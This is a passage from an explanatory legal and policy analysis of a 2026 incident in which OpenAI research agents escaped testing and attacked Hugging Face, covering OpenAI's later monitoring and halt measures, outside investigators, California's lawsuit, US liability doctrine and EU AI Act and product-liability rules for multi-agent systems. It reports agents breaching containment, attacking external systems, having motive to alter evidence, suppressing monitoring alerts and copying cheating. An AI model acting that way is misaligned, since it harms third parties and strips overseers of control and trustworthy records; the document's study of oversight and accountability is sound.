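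In Solozobov's analysis of agent systems, nobody had kept most of the missing evidence. At OpenAI, the agents had a motive to change the evidence and were learning how. A company that expects to rely on a trace after an accident should therefore store it where the agents cannot write to it, and keep a separate record of what the agents' computers did.

### What OpenAI changed

OpenAI removed Artifactory from the research environment and reduced the agents' network access. It is also training models to resist messages from unverified channels. Two of its changes directly concern who can stop a run.

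The first is a new rule about alarms. AI monitors now read the chains of thought of frontier models in training and testing, and OpenAI aims to notify staff within 30 minutes of anything worrying. The most serious alerts page someone at any hour. If staff cannot show conclusively within 30 minutes that the alarm is false, OpenAI expects them to pause the work. In August the company was building a system to end a test automatically if nobody answered the page.

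The second is a central halt. In July, responders had to track down and stop the runs while the agents were still active. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, from November 2026, describes a system that can stop a job's model output within 35 seconds of an order. It also reports that when containment failed again and a research model gained limited access to the internet, the company this time paused the training and testing of its most capable models, from 20 September to 1 October.

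The table lists these changes and two related ones alongside the opportunities OpenAI missed. The last column is an untested judgement.

| Missed chance | Later change | Would it have helped? |
|---|---|---|
| Late May: a team's observation did not reach the incident leaders | Set triggers for reporting misbehaviour to safety and security teams | Probably, if the team had recognised the message board as serious |
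| 27 June: staff let the run continue | Pause unless staff can show within 30 minutes that the alarm is false | Yes, if the rule also covers alerts from ordinary security tools |
| 7 July: tests restarted after the rebuild | Clear authority over who may approve a restart | Only if that person had known about the message board |
| 19 July: over five hours passed between the alert and the first halt | Central halt within 35 seconds of an order | Partly, because someone still has to give the order |

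The 30-minute rule looks like the most valuable of the four because it requires staff to have a reason to let a run continue, whereas on 27 June they seem to have needed a reason to stop it. A way to halt the run quickly would have made no difference that day, because nobody wanted to use it.

OpenAI also says that its current monitors would have paged the security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. That is believable, but OpenAI improved those monitors using what it had learned about this behaviour. In preliminary experiments, the instructions and software from its Codex programming product cut attempts to break into infrastructure during ExploitGym by a factor of more than 100. OpenAI does not say whether the agents in those experiments had hundreds of other agents encouraging them.

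### What outsiders could examine

OpenAI invited Wijk and colleagues in, and they praise its openness. It gave them transcripts with unedited reasoning, let them talk to nine of its researchers and twice asked them back to study more data. It also set the limits of the investigation. The agreed questions concerned the models, their instructions and behaviour, and whether the test had contributed. The investigators were not to examine:

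- the earlier episodes in training, or how the behaviour had arisen there
- the attack on OpenAI's own systems after 13 July
- whether the agents had hacked other targets that were unconnected with Hugging Face
- how well OpenAI's safeguards had worked
- how OpenAI had handled the incident and what it planned to change

The investigators could not run the research model either, because OpenAI had deactivated and encrypted it. So outsiders have examined the agents' conduct in great detail, but not the decisions of the people in charge. The on-call staff gave their advice of 27 June within the dates that the investigators could study, but the public has only OpenAI's account of who knew what at the time.

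The company could also remove any non-public information from the published findings. It allowed 30 verbatim excerpts of the agents' reasoning, while the private version had more than 100. Wijk and colleagues say that, apart from the cuts they point out, OpenAI removed nothing that mattered to their conclusions. They took no payment, although they used about $400,000 worth of free computing. They also acknowledge that they did not want to discourage other companies from inviting investigators, and that this affected some of their drafting and editing choices. Investigators who depend on invitations will find it hard to be as blunt as those with a legal right of entry.

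According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*, METR wants AI companies to track such incidents and thoroughly investigate the worst ones, with independent researchers leading or reviewing the work. It also wants those researchers to be able to run the models and study the training data, access that this investigation lacked. METR had already counted 44 cases in which agents from major developers acted against their users' intentions, escaped from tests or faked results.

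That proposal still relies on the companies' consent. One reader of the LessWrong copy of the *Brief independent investigation* wanted the kind of access the US National Transportation Safety Board has when it investigates a plane crash. The reader suggested that the law should require this access for incidents above a certain severity if companies will not grant it.

There is a strong case for making investigations compulsory. A company with something to hide has the most reason to refuse an investigation or narrow its scope, and it can choose when to speak. Fortune's *AI executives demand OpenAI release more details* (2026) reports that on 23 July OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, dodged journalists' questions because the company was still investigating. The full accounts came out a month later. But employees may say less to an official with legal powers than to someone their employer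 has invited. The law could reduce that problem by barring their statements from later lawsuits. It would also have to define a serious incident in advance, and on 27 June the people closest to this one did not think it was serious enough to stop a test.

METR and Redwood could ask questions within agreed limits and publish a judgement, but they could not impose the consequences that accountability in Bovens's sense requires. A court can impose them, and can also order a company to hand over documents. California sued OpenAI over the attack in November 2026.

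## California's suit against OpenAI and American rules on who is liable

On 16 November 2026, California sued OpenAI over the attack on Hugging Face and similar incidents. The state's attorney general, Rob Bonta, filed the case in San Francisco Superior Court against two corporations, the OpenAI Foundation and OpenAI Group PBC. He also included placeholders for 100 unnamed defendants, a common practice in California that lets a plaintiff add people or companies later.

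California Attorney General Bonta's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* calls the break-in "OpenAI's attack on Hugging Face" and dismisses talk of "rogue" AI as science fiction. Bonta argues that the attack was "entirely foreseeable" because OpenAI chose to test models it knew were dangerous, and did so in a flawed environment without proper oversight.

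### Two claims that don't depend on tracing

One claim is public nuisance, which in California means something that harms or endangers a considerable number of people at once. *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (Boone, 2026) reports Bonta's argument that OpenAI's practices could endanger critical infrastructure, institutions and the public. Public nuisances are usually physical, such as a polluted river, but in 2017 a California appeal court largely upheld a nuisance judgment against three companies that had promoted lead paint for use inside homes while knowing the danger. Their knowledge was central to that case, which may be why Bonta says OpenAI acted "knowingly".

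Bonta argues that the danger lies in how OpenAI tests its models, though OpenAI could reply that the July attack lasted a few days and hit one company, not the public. Bonta adds in the complaint that OpenAI and others have since discovered similar attacks, including some on foreign governments' health databases.

The other claim falls under California's Unfair Competition Law, which forbids business practices that are unlawful, unfair or likely to deceive the public. Bonta argues that OpenAI promised secure test environments and robust monitoring, then broke its own policies. According to Headwaters Wire's *California sues OpenAI, alleging its AI agents escaped testing and attacked websites* (2026), an AI-assisted summary of the complaint, those policies included the continuous monitoring described in OpenAI's published safety policy, the Preparedness Framework.

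Neither claim requires the state to show which of the 700 agents took the decisive step. Which agent took it matters much less when one company trained the agents, ran them and had promised to watch them.

Nothing in the complaint is a finding, although some of it matches what OpenAI has already published.

| The state's allegation | What other accounts show |
|---|---|
| Hundreds of agents attacked Hugging Face for about two and a half days | OpenAI's outside investigators counted about 700 agents in the attack |
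| OpenAI ignored or missed signs in the weeks before that agents had escaped | OpenAI has described an alert on 27 June, after which staff let the run continue |
| OpenAI has lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing | Bonta says OpenAI admitted this to the attorney general's office; the company's reported reply does not mention the figure |
| OpenAI misled its customers and the public about its safeguards | Unproven |
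| OpenAI obstructed the state's investigation | OpenAI says it has engaged constructively with the attorney general's office |
| The attack was "entirely foreseeable" | A question for the court |

### What the state wants and how OpenAI replied

Bonta wants a judge to order OpenAI to change its practices and give up any profits it made from them. Smalley (2026) reports in *California sues OpenAI for Hugging Face and other incidents* that the state also wants OpenAI to repay money that people and organisations lost, and to pay $2,500 per violation for each defendant found responsible.

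Those penalties depend on what the court counts as a violation. Eighty losses of control would cost each defendant $200,000. Headwaters Wire mentions roughly 17,600 separate actions by the attacking agents, which would cost $44 million at the same rate. For a company of OpenAI's size, an order to change how it tests models would probably matter more than either sum.

OpenAI spokesperson Drew Pusateri told Boone that the suit "appears to single out OpenAI" over a problem that every major AI lab has identified. He also pointed to the reports OpenAI has published and the safeguards it has strengthened since July.

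The case has barely begun. On 23 November, The News International's *California Attorney General gives details of lawsuit against OpenAI* (2026) still reported only Bonta's side, taken from a newsletter that accused OpenAI of putting "growth and speed ahead of safety". Defendants in California generally have 30 days to respond after receiving a complaint, so OpenAI's formal answer was not yet due in early December.

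### Blaming the AI is not a defence

California's Assembly Bill 316, in force since 1 January 2026, also limits what defendants can argue. A defendant who developed, modified or used an AI system that allegedly harmed the plaintiff may not argue that the AI caused the harm autonomously. The statute creates no new claim and leaves other defences available. A defendant can still dispute that its system caused the harm, argue that nobody could have foreseen it, or show that someone else was at fault.

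A company may not plead that its agents acted on their own, but it can make part of the same argument by pleading that no reasonable company would have expected them to act that way. This is harder to argue because the company has to discuss what it knew. OpenAI makes this kind of argument when it describes a "rare and unexpected confluence of events", and the main evidence against it is the alert of 27 June. The court may also have to decide whether AB 316 applies at all when the state sues on behalf of the public.

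Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the national consumer-protection agency, also rejects the idea of agents as independent actors. *Why AI Agent Liability Follows The Instruction* (Hennis, 2026) relays Reuters' report of his remarks at a Reuters event in Austin on 25 September 2026. He objected to the idea that an agent can "break loose" and pursue its own wishes, since nobody asks what to do about a tool that did what someone told it to. He added that when companies had described systems acting beyond human control, audit trails later showed that the systems had followed someone's instructions. He also raised the possibility that the FTC could use its authority over undisclosed data breaches against AI developers.

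These conference remarks are not binding, but the agency has since acted. Ruberry (2026), in *US watchdog to investigate AI labs for potential consumer harms*, reported an FTC investigation of OpenAI and Anthropic on 30 September.

Hennis concludes that liability follows control, which fits the July attack because OpenAI controlled the network and the agents' budgets and could stop the test. Ferguson's point about audit trails fits less well, because nobody at OpenAI had told the agents to attack Hugging Face.

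Zweifel-Keegan observes in *A view from DC* that companies are liable under consumer-protection law for what their agents do, but that criminal hacking laws may be narrower. Those laws generally require somebody to have intended the break-in.

### Negligence and reasonable care

A private victim's suit would probably rest on negligence, though California's does not. A company is negligent if it fails to take reasonable care and so harms someone it had a duty to protect. *Position*, a 2024 conference paper, argues that AI agents make it harder to determine who is best able to prevent the harm and how much care is reasonable.

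The American judge Learned Hand gave a well-known answer to the second question in 1947. A precaution is reasonable if its burden is less than the probability of the harm multiplied by the size of the loss, or B < P × L. Suppose the 300 misdirected refunds in the first section's example averaged $50, for a loss of $15,000, and one test order for a gift would have cost the shop $100 in staff time. The test was worth doing if the chance of such a fault was greater than 1 in 150. The formula is only a guide, since juries rarely have figures this precise.

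Harm is usually foreseeable if the defendant should have expected that general kind of harm, even if not the exact sequence of events. Thompson's test is similar. If OpenAI's staff should have expected agents with internet access to break into somebody's computers, they need not have expected an attack on Hugging Face in particular.

Pusateri's complaint that every major lab has the same problem would carry limited weight in a negligence case. In a 1932 case about tugboats that lost their barges in a storm, Hand held the owners responsible for not having working radios, even though few tugs carried them. Common practice is evidence of what is reasonable, but a whole industry can be careless. *California sues OpenAI over AI agents' summer hacking spree* (Johnson, 2026) reports testimony to Congress that many leading AI companies rely mainly on other AI systems to monitor the models they test.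 A jury could decide that this was reasonable or that none of the companies was doing enough. If every lab already knew about the problem, each would also find it harder to call an incident unforeseeable.

### Several wrongdoers and one loss

When several careless parties cause a single harm, American law often lets the victim collect the whole sum from any one of them, leaving that party to recover the others' shares. California keeps this rule, called joint and several liability, for financial losses. Other states limit some or all defendants to their own share.

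In the database example, the Shapley values assign $40,000 of the $60,000 loss to the orchestrator's owner and $10,000 to each worker's owner. If a jury divided the fault the same way under joint and several liability, the victim could collect all $60,000 from worker A's owner, who would then have to pursue the other two owners for $50,000. If the orchestrator's owner had gone bankrupt, the workers' owners would have to cover its $40,000, whereas the victim would lose that amount if each owner were liable only for its own share.

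The rule therefore makes it less urgent for the victim to work out how much each party contributed to the harm, since the victim can be paid first. It also gives companies a reason to care whose agents theirs work with, because they may have to pay the share of a partner that lacks money or insurance.

### Legal subagents and software sub-agents

Lawyers use "agent" in an older sense, for a person or company that agrees to act on behalf of another, the principal, and under the principal's control. A subagent is someone the agent appoints to do part of that work. Under section 3.15 of the American Law Institute's Restatement (Third) of Agency, a 2006 summary of case law that courts often follow, an agent who appoints a subagent is responsible to the principal for what the subagent does. If a landlord hires a property manager, and the manager brings in a rent collector who loses the rent, the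 manager is responsible to the landlord for the loss, even if the collector had excellent references.

The rule applies only if the manager has the landlord's actual or apparent authority to appoint the collector. If the landlord hired the collector directly, the manager and collector are fellow agents, and the manager is not liable for the collector's conduct just because they work together.

This does not provide a ready-made rule for orchestrators, because software cannot be a legal agent. An agent has to consent to the role and owes the principal duties, such as loyalty, that a court can enforce. A program cannot legally consent or owe duties, and it has no money. The Restatement's commentary treats a program as an instrument of the person who uses it, even when it malfunctions unexpectedly. A court would therefore not treat Claude as the "principal" of its sub-agents, even if Anthropic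 calls it that.

The analogy is unnecessary when the whole system belongs to one company. When Anthropic's lead agent starts five sub-agents, Anthropic is legally using a single elaborate tool. The same is true of OpenAI's self-appointed coordinator and the agents that followed its instructions.

The analogy works better between companies, because a company can be a legal agent. If a travel firm agrees to arrange a customer's trip and its orchestrator passes the hotel booking to another firm's agent, the second firm could be a subagent, and the travel firm would answer for it. But it is doubtful whether the second firm was properly appointed, because the customer may never have agreed to it and the orchestrator, rather than an employee, may have chosen it. Frankfurt Kurnit's *Agentic AI Part II*, a law firm's guide, says that the outcome will probably depend on how much authority the consumer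 delegated, what others could reasonably infer from the agent's setup, and what confirmations its workflow included. It describes related questions about consumer consent as unsettled.

In *Who Is Accountable for the Acts of AI Systems?* (Farrar, 2026), Jordi Weinstock of Harvard's Berkman Klein Center describes a person whose agent spreads a task across thousands of sub-agents, so that nobody can easily reconstruct what happened. Weinstock, Joshua Joseph and Jonathan Zittrain would sort AI systems by how dangerous they are and whether somebody can be held accountable for them. They compare dangerous systems under human control to pit bulls, which need strict rules and have owners who pay for the harm they do, and dangerous systems that nobody controls to wolves.

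The comparison is useful because an owner can be liable for a bite without anyone explaining why the dog bit. Farrar presents the July attack as a version of the wolf scenario, but OpenAI's agents had an owner, which California easily identified. They were more like pit bulls that had escaped over a fence their owner had already seen them climb.

### Who would owe what for the misdirected refunds

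In the refund example, the person who paid for the broken vase has the simplest claim. The shop owed that person a refund, and paying somebody else doesn't settle the debt. AB 316 would bar the shop from blaming an autonomous system, but the buyer hardly needs the statute and doesn't need to know that the vendor exists.

The 300 recipients generally have to give back money they received by mistake. At $50 each, the shop may decide not to chase them.

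The shop's main claim against the vendor would be for breach of contract. California courts are reluctant to allow negligence claims for purely financial losses, especially when a contract already covers the matter. A clause capping the vendor's liability at a month's fees could therefore affect the outcome more than any analysis of the trace. Section 3.15 would not make the vendor liable for the refund firm's mistakes, because the shop bought the refund service itself. If the vendor had agreed to handle returns from start to finish and brought in the refund firm, it could have been liable for the firm's mistakes as well as its own.

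Of the firms in the example, the refund firm is the closest to a legal agent, because it pays out the shop's money on the shop's behalf. It owes the shop reasonable care. Its defence is that it paid the account it was told to pay. That defence is good unless a competent refund firm would have compared that account with the original payment.

The model developer would probably owe nothing. AB 316 covers developers, but the model passed on exactly the number the vendor's specification required, so the developer has no fault of its own to defend.

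### When the agents belong to different companies

The parties in the refund example at least knew about one another. Anita Srinivasan considers a harder case, in which company X's agent hands a task to company Y's agent, which calls company Z's, and the harm comes from how the agents interact. Srinivasan argues that three legal doctrines then become hard to apply.

Product liability law distinguishes the maker of a component from the company that assembles the finished product. That distinction works when the parts are fixed, but an orchestrator may pick its parts during the run, and its developer may never have heard of them. Employers' liability requires a principal who authorised the conduct, but the chain of authority breaks when agents delegate across companies by themselves. Joint liability is available in theory, but without a record of what passed between the agents, a victim may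 not be able to show that any particular company contributed to the harm.

The argument about employers' liability is the weakest. Employers can be liable even for acts they forbade, if an employee did them in the course of the job. The bigger obstacle to applying this rule is that none of these agents is an employee. Srinivasan also objects that AB 316 doesn't specify which of the three companies loses the autonomy defence. On its wording, all of them do, since it covers everyone who developed, modified or used the AI, but it leaves open how they should divide the damages.

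The missing records are a more serious problem, but courts have dealt with similar ones. In *Summers v. Tice* (1948), two hunters carelessly fired towards a companion, and nobody could tell whose shot had hit the man's eye. California's Supreme Court held both liable unless one could prove that the shot came from the other. In *Ybarra v. Spangard* (1944), a patient woke from an operation with an injured shoulder, and the same court required the medical staff who had been in charge to explain their conduct. A court that extended these cases to AI agents would put the burden of explaining the harm on the company that failed to keep logs. But both hunters in *Summers* had been careless. When agents that each work properly cause harm together, there may be no careless company to shift the burden to.

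Herbosch argues in *Liability for AI Agents* (2025) that AI largely fits traditional liability analysis. According to The Regulatory Review's *Regulating Agentic Artificial Intelligence*, Herbosch makes an exception for complex systems. A chain of agents from three companies is surely a complex system.

Srinivasan proposes three remedies:

- Regulators should require a log of every handoff between agents, showing which agent acted, what instructions it received, what it produced and who built it.
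- Each agent should have a verifiable identity that links it to a developer.
- Legislators should say how several developers share liability. They could make each liable for everything, divide the loss by fault, or presume that the orchestrating agent's developer is mainly responsible unless it can show otherwise.

The presumption is the most useful of the three allocation rules for a victim, who usually knows which product they were using but not which other agents it called. It also puts the burden on a company that could restrict which outside agents its orchestrator may use. It would be unfair to a developer whose customer had removed those restrictions if the developer had no chance to rebut it.

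Rossini (2026), in *When AI Agents Act, Who Answers?*, sees essential gaps in liability for AI agents, especially for model developers. A developer could escape liability because it usually has no contract with the victim, its terms of use pass risks on to the deployer, and it can argue that the harm depended on how someone else set up the agents. But some risks come from the model, such as the tendency to copy a teammate's cheating that Vaid measured. Only the developer can retrain a flawed model, although a deployer can choose a safer one.

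### Whether to make developers liable for more

Axios' *Making companies liable could rein in runaway AI* (2026) describes the main dispute as whether companies should pay for all the harm their agents cause or only for harm that reasonable precautions would have prevented. In one of its examples, an Australian asked an agent to get a place in a sold-out fitness class, and the agent allegedly hacked the booking system and removed somebody else. Under strict liability, the victim would not have to prove that anyone was careless, but legislators would still have to decide whether the user, the model developer or another company should pay.

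In *Liability Could Rein In Rogue AI Agents. Current Law Falls Short*, Weil (2026) proposes three changes to the law to make AI companies liable for their systems' conduct and for catastrophic risks. In a 2024 article, Weil proposed strict liability for some advanced AI, with extra damages when a small harm revealed the risk of a harm too large for any company to pay for. The July attack fits that description, because Hugging Face survived but the same behaviour could have done far more damage elsewhere.

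Law360's *Senate Panel Seeks To Hold AI Giants Liable For Rogue Hacks* reports that several senators from both parties are pushing for civil and criminal liability. Stanciuc's (2026) *Trump's AI liability push leaves rogue-agent blame unclear* reports that the White House prefers lawsuits to new rules, but that experts doubt current law covers rogue agents.

There are good arguments against going further. Ferguson, then an FTC commissioner, made one in 2024 when he dissented from the agency's settlement with Rytr, whose AI writing tool could produce fake reviews. As Zweifel-Keegan recalls, he warned that penalising the developer of a general-purpose tool because others might use it to deceive people could discourage innovation. The same reasoning would protect a model developer when a deployer gives an agent powers it shouldn't have. In Hennis's example, a sales team that lets an agent merge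 customer records without review is responsible for giving that permission, although the developer is still responsible for faulty merging logic.

The argument is strongest when somebody else builds the orchestrator to do harm. In November 2025, Anthropic disclosed that a group it believed to be sponsored by the Chinese state had used Claude in an espionage campaign against about 30 organisations. The attackers had built the orchestrator and were clearly the most to blame, but an American court is unlikely ever to reach them. Anthropic could see part of the activity and cut off the accounts. Its liability to the victims, if any, would depend on whether its safeguards were reasonable.

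None of this helps OpenAI much in the California case. OpenAI developed the model, deployed it and operated the network, so there was no customer to share the blame.

Ramakrishnan, writing in the *Yale Journal on Regulation*, raises an objection that does apply to OpenAI. The threat of lawsuits may discourage AI developers from investigating and disclosing new risks, and society depends heavily on developers to find them. Bonta's complaint gives companies some reason to worry because, Boone reports, it cites OpenAI's own disclosure that agents used inside the company could suppress monitoring alerts, along with an OpenAI research report on how models become harder to supervise as they improve. California's evidence rules generally stop a plaintiff from using repairs made after an accident to prove negligence, but they don't protect everything a company publishes about what went wrong.

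Hyperdimensional's *How Should AI Liability Work? (Part II)* opposes the advocates of liability but grants that they have a point in hoping it will start a "race to the top" in safety. Ramakrishnan would still have government or neutral experts check in advance that developers are investigating and reducing the risks, so that a developer could no longer protect itself by choosing not to look.

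## European Union law: suppliers, integrators and deployers

Ramakrishnan wants somebody to check AI developers before anything goes wrong, and the European Union's AI Act, passed in 2024, goes some way towards this. It sets duties in advance for companies that supply or use AI, and regulators can fine those that break them. The Act gives injured people no right to compensation, so they must rely on national law and, for products supplied from 9 December 2026, a new EU directive on defective products.

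### Models, systems and deployers

The Act distinguishes AI models from AI systems. A company that supplies a general-purpose model, such as Claude or GPT, must document it and inform the companies that build on it. If the model is powerful enough to pose what the Act calls systemic risk, the company must also test it, reduce the risks and report serious incidents.

An AI system is the product that people use. Its provider is whoever develops it, or has it developed, and puts it on the market or into service under its own name, according to the definition reproduced on artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 25* page. *AI Agents Under EU Law* (Nannini, Smith and colleagues, 2026) points out that an agent built on another company's model is therefore subject to two sets of rules, and that different companies may owe the duties. In the misdirected refunds example, the model developer supplies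 the model, the vendor and the refund firm each provide a system, and the shop is a deployer.

*General-Purpose AI under the EU AI Act* (Teichmann, 2026) lists integrators among the key actors, but the Act has no such role. A company that combines other firms' agents has to work out whether it is a provider, a deployer or both.

The Act doesn't define "agent" either. The European Commission's *How are AI agents addressed within the AI Act* says the existing definitions of a system and a model are enough to cover agents, but calls its thinking on the subject "only preliminary".

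### Four articles and a shop that offers credit

The Act's most detailed duties apply only to high-risk systems, which are mainly safety components of regulated products and systems used for sensitive purposes such as recruitment or credit scoring. In Nannini and colleagues' classification, an agent that answers customers and processes refunds is not normally high-risk, but it becomes so if it feeds into decisions about credit or insurance.

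Suppose the shop starts letting customers pay in instalments. One agent collects each customer's order history, another scores the risk that the customer won't pay, and the orchestrator announces the decision.

Article 12 would require this system to record events automatically, including those that help identify risks. The provider and the deployer must each keep the logs under their control for at least six months. An investigator of the misdirected refunds would need to combine logs held by different companies, but the Act doesn't expressly require anyone to do this. *SARC* (Besanson, 2026) proposes records, designed partly with the Act in mind, that preserve attribution from agent to agent.

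Under Article 14, on human oversight, the provider must design the system so that people can understand its limits, notice anomalies, override its output and stop it safely. A stop button that halted the orchestrator but left its sub-agents running would probably not be enough.

Under Article 26, the deployer must follow the provider's instructions, monitor the system, and assign oversight to people with the training and authority to do it. If the deployer has reason to think that the system presents a serious risk, it must suspend use and inform the provider and the authorities. OpenAI's staff had the power to stop the test on 27 June, but no rule required them to use it. Article 26 does impose such a requirement, but only on deployers of high-risk systems.

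Article 25 determines when somebody else becomes the provider. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) list three ways this can happen:

- A company puts its own name or trademark on a high-risk system that is already on the market.
- It substantially modifies such a system, which remains high-risk.
- It changes the intended purpose of another system so that the system becomes high-risk.

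If the vendor sold its orchestrator only for customer service, the shop would fall into the third group when it began using the orchestrator for credit decisions. The shop would then take over the provider's duties, including risk management and technical documentation. Few online shops could meet these duties without the vendor's help.

*Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, requires the original provider to help by supplying adequate technical documentation, disclosing known limitations and failure modes, and giving access for testing. The provider owes none of this help if it clearly specified that nobody should turn its system into a high-risk one. One clause in the vendor's contract could therefore leave the shop to meet all the duties without the vendor's documentation.

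A vendor can't simply add that clause and keep selling to lenders. Under the draft guidelines, excluding high-risk uses in the terms of service has no effect if the marketing promotes them. A system sold as suitable for almost anything may also be high-risk from the start, in which case the vendor is the provider.

Article 25 also requires a written agreement between the provider of a high-risk system and the suppliers of the models, tools and services in it. The agreement must specify the information and technical access that the provider needs to comply. Free and open-source components are exempt, except for general-purpose models. The Omnibus made breaches of these duties punishable by fines. For a large company, the maximum is €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

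A written agreement is hard to reconcile with an orchestrator that chooses its sub-agents during a run, so in practice the provider would have to limit the orchestrator to sub-agents from firms that had already signed. This would also help in Anita Srinivasan's case of three companies whose agents call one another, because somebody would have a list of the companies.

### One system or several

According to the law firm Arthur Cox, the Commission's draft guidelines treat several AI systems as one if they have a combined purpose, or joint outputs, that materially influence a decision about an individual. This extends to agents that coordinate linked actions for a high-risk purpose. Regulators following the guidelines would therefore not assess the shop's three agents separately. If they did, only the agent that scores customers would clearly be high-risk.

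Another firm, Freshfields, notes a narrow exception for components that are genuinely separable and do only procedural or preparatory work. An agent that only converts order records into another format might qualify, but one that selects which orders go to the scoring agent probably wouldn't, because the selection could change the result.

The guidelines deal only with whether a system is high-risk, but whether the three agents count as one system or three also affects logging and oversight. If they are one system, its provider needs a record that covers every handoff and a control that stops every agent. If they are three, each provider can log only its own part, and nobody has to cover the whole. The logging and oversight requirements in Articles 12 and 14 apply to "high-risk AI systems", so it would be odd to count the agents as one system for classification and as three for everything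 else.

Who provides a combined system is less clear when the parts come from different companies. It is probably whoever assembled them for the high-risk purpose and put the result into service under its own name. Here that would be the shop, or the vendor if it sold the whole package for credit decisions. The European Commission is preparing separate guidelines on Article 25. Neither set will be binding, since only the EU's Court of Justice can give a final interpretation.

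Nannini and colleagues advise a provider to start by listing everything its agents can do outside the system, the data they handle, the systems they connect to and the people they affect. This suits orchestration because a provider can't predict an orchestrator's plan but can list the tools and partners available to it. They also conclude that a high-risk agent whose behaviour drifts in ways nobody can trace cannot currently meet the Act's requirements.

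### What applies now

Companies will not have to comply with any of these four articles until December 2027 at the earliest. The Omnibus postponed them because technical standards and national authorities were not ready.

| Duty | Original date | Current date |
|---|---|---|
| Duties of general-purpose model providers | 2 August 2025 | Unchanged; models already on the market have until 2 August 2027 |
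| Telling people that they are dealing with AI (Article 50) | 2 August 2026 | Unchanged |
| Articles 12, 14, 25 and 26 for listed uses, such as credit scoring | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
| The same articles for AI in regulated products | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |

The delay may last longer for some products. A high-risk system already on the market when the rules start to apply is exempt until its design changes significantly, unless public authorities are meant to use it. The vendor could therefore keep selling an unchanged version to new customers. It is unclear whether replacing a sub-agent's model would count as a significant change, which matters because developers replace models often.

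Model providers already have duties, which the European Commission has been able to enforce with fines since 2 August 2026. National authorities gained their powers over AI systems on the same day, although the Data Protection Report (2026) notes that enforcement can begin only where a member state has set up its authority. Companies must also take steps to support their staff's understanding of AI, but the Omnibus removed the requirement to ensure that this understanding is sufficient.

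For the refund system, the main duty in force comes from Article 50, which requires the vendor to design the orchestrator so that customers know they are dealing with AI. Guidelines from July 2026 go further for agents. According to the law firm Mishcon de Reya, an agent that may deal with people must disclose that it is artificial and on whose behalf it is acting, even when it is one of several. The refund agent would presumably name the shop, so the customer still might not learn that the refund firm exists. The guidelines take effect only on formal adoption, which the European Commission's *Approval of the content of the draft Communication from the Commission* (2026) postponed until all the translations were ready.

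The Omnibus also generally gives the Commission's AI Office sole charge of supervising both the model and the system when the same company, or group of companies, makes both. Anthropic's Research would therefore have one supervisor, while the shop's system would have at least two, because a national authority would supervise the vendor and the Commission would supervise the model developer.

The AI Office can enter a company's premises in the EU, copy records, question staff and order the company to preserve data. Wijk and colleagues had none of these powers when they investigated OpenAI. However, the Act excludes most testing of AI before release, so the AI Office's powers might not have covered the July attack.

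### Liability for defective software

*Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024), the European Union's new Product Liability Directive, covers compensation for damage that defective products cause. It replaces a 1985 directive and keeps strict liability for such damage.

Article 4 of the directive now names software as a product. DataGuidance's *EU* notes that the directive's preamble treats a developer of AI systems as a manufacturer. The preamble also covers software that customers use over the internet.

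The directive applies to products placed on the market or put into service after 8 December 2026. Products supplied by that date stay under the 1985 rules. The original text had 9 December, which would have left products supplied on that day under neither law. The EU corrected the date in May 2026.

Member states have until 9 December 2026 to write the directive into national law. If a state is late, an injured person generally can't sue a company on the basis of the directive alone. But that state's courts must still interpret existing national law in line with the directive as far as they can.

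Under Article 8, the manufacturer of the whole product is liable for a defective component that it integrated or allowed someone else to integrate. The component's maker is also liable if the component made the product defective. Components can be intangible and include connected digital services, so another company's sub-agent could count as a component.

A vendor's liability could therefore depend heavily on how its orchestrator finds sub-agents. A vendor that builds in the refund firm's agent is liable for that agent's defects. But according to the preamble, a manufacturer doesn't consent to a connection merely by making it technically possible. A vendor whose orchestrator can call any agent on the internet might escape liability for those agents' defects, which would reward the riskier design.

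Article 7 reduces this problem. A court deciding whether a product is defective must consider the foreseeable effects of other products that people can be expected to connect to it. An orchestrator that followed instructions from any agent it found could be defective in itself. The provision could also cover some emergent effects, because a court could find the orchestrator unsafe in combination with agents that were not themselves defective.

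### Proof without finding the faulty agent

The injured person still has to prove the defect, the damage and the causal link between them, but Articles 9 and 10 make this easier. Once the claim is plausible, the court can order the defendant to disclose relevant evidence, with protection for trade secrets. It can also require the defendant to present the evidence in a form that is easy to understand, which would help with traces as long as those from the July attack.

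Article 10 then sets out several presumptions, all of which the defendant can rebut:

- The court presumes a defect if the defendant fails to disclose the evidence, if the product broke a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent that kind of damage, or if it obviously malfunctioned in ordinary use.
- The court presumes causation if the product is defective and the damage is typical of such a defect.
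- If technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult despite disclosure, the court presumes the defect, the causal link or both, provided the claimant shows that what it presumes is likely.

The first presumption may not help a claimant against a company that never kept a trace, because a company has to disclose only the evidence it has. The third presumption may help in that case. Once Article 12 of the AI Act applies, the claimant could also argue that a high-risk system without logs broke a mandatory safety rule, although a court might not accept that logging was meant to prevent the damage in question.

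If several companies are liable for the same damage, Article 12 of the directive makes their liability joint and several, as California's rule does for financial losses. Neither a third party's contribution to the harm nor a contract clause reduces what the manufacturer owes the victim. The company that pays can pursue the others under national law, though a large manufacturer can agree to give up that right against a small supplier of software components.

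Under Article 11, the supplier of a component isn't liable if it proves that the defect is attributable to the design of the larger product or to instructions from that product's manufacturer. To use this defence, a sub-agent's owner must show that the fault lay in how somebody else used the agent.

Manufacturers can also argue that nobody could have discovered the defect, given the scientific knowledge available while the product was under their control. The test is objective, so what the company itself had read doesn't matter. Published experiments on teams of agents, such as those on sepsis software and copied cheating, should make the defence harder to use for similar failures. Member states may, within limits, keep or introduce rules that remove the defence.

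### Misdirected refunds and deleted photographs

The directive would not compensate the person who paid for the broken vase. Article 6 covers death and injury, damage to property, and the loss of data, but excludes property and data used for professional purposes. Money sent to the wrong account is a purely financial loss, which Article 6 does not cover. The buyer still has a contract with the shop and can demand the refund under national law, as in America.

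The shop can't claim against the vendor under the directive either, because only natural persons can. The same limits would rule out claims by Hugging Face and by the owner of the customer database in the earlier example.

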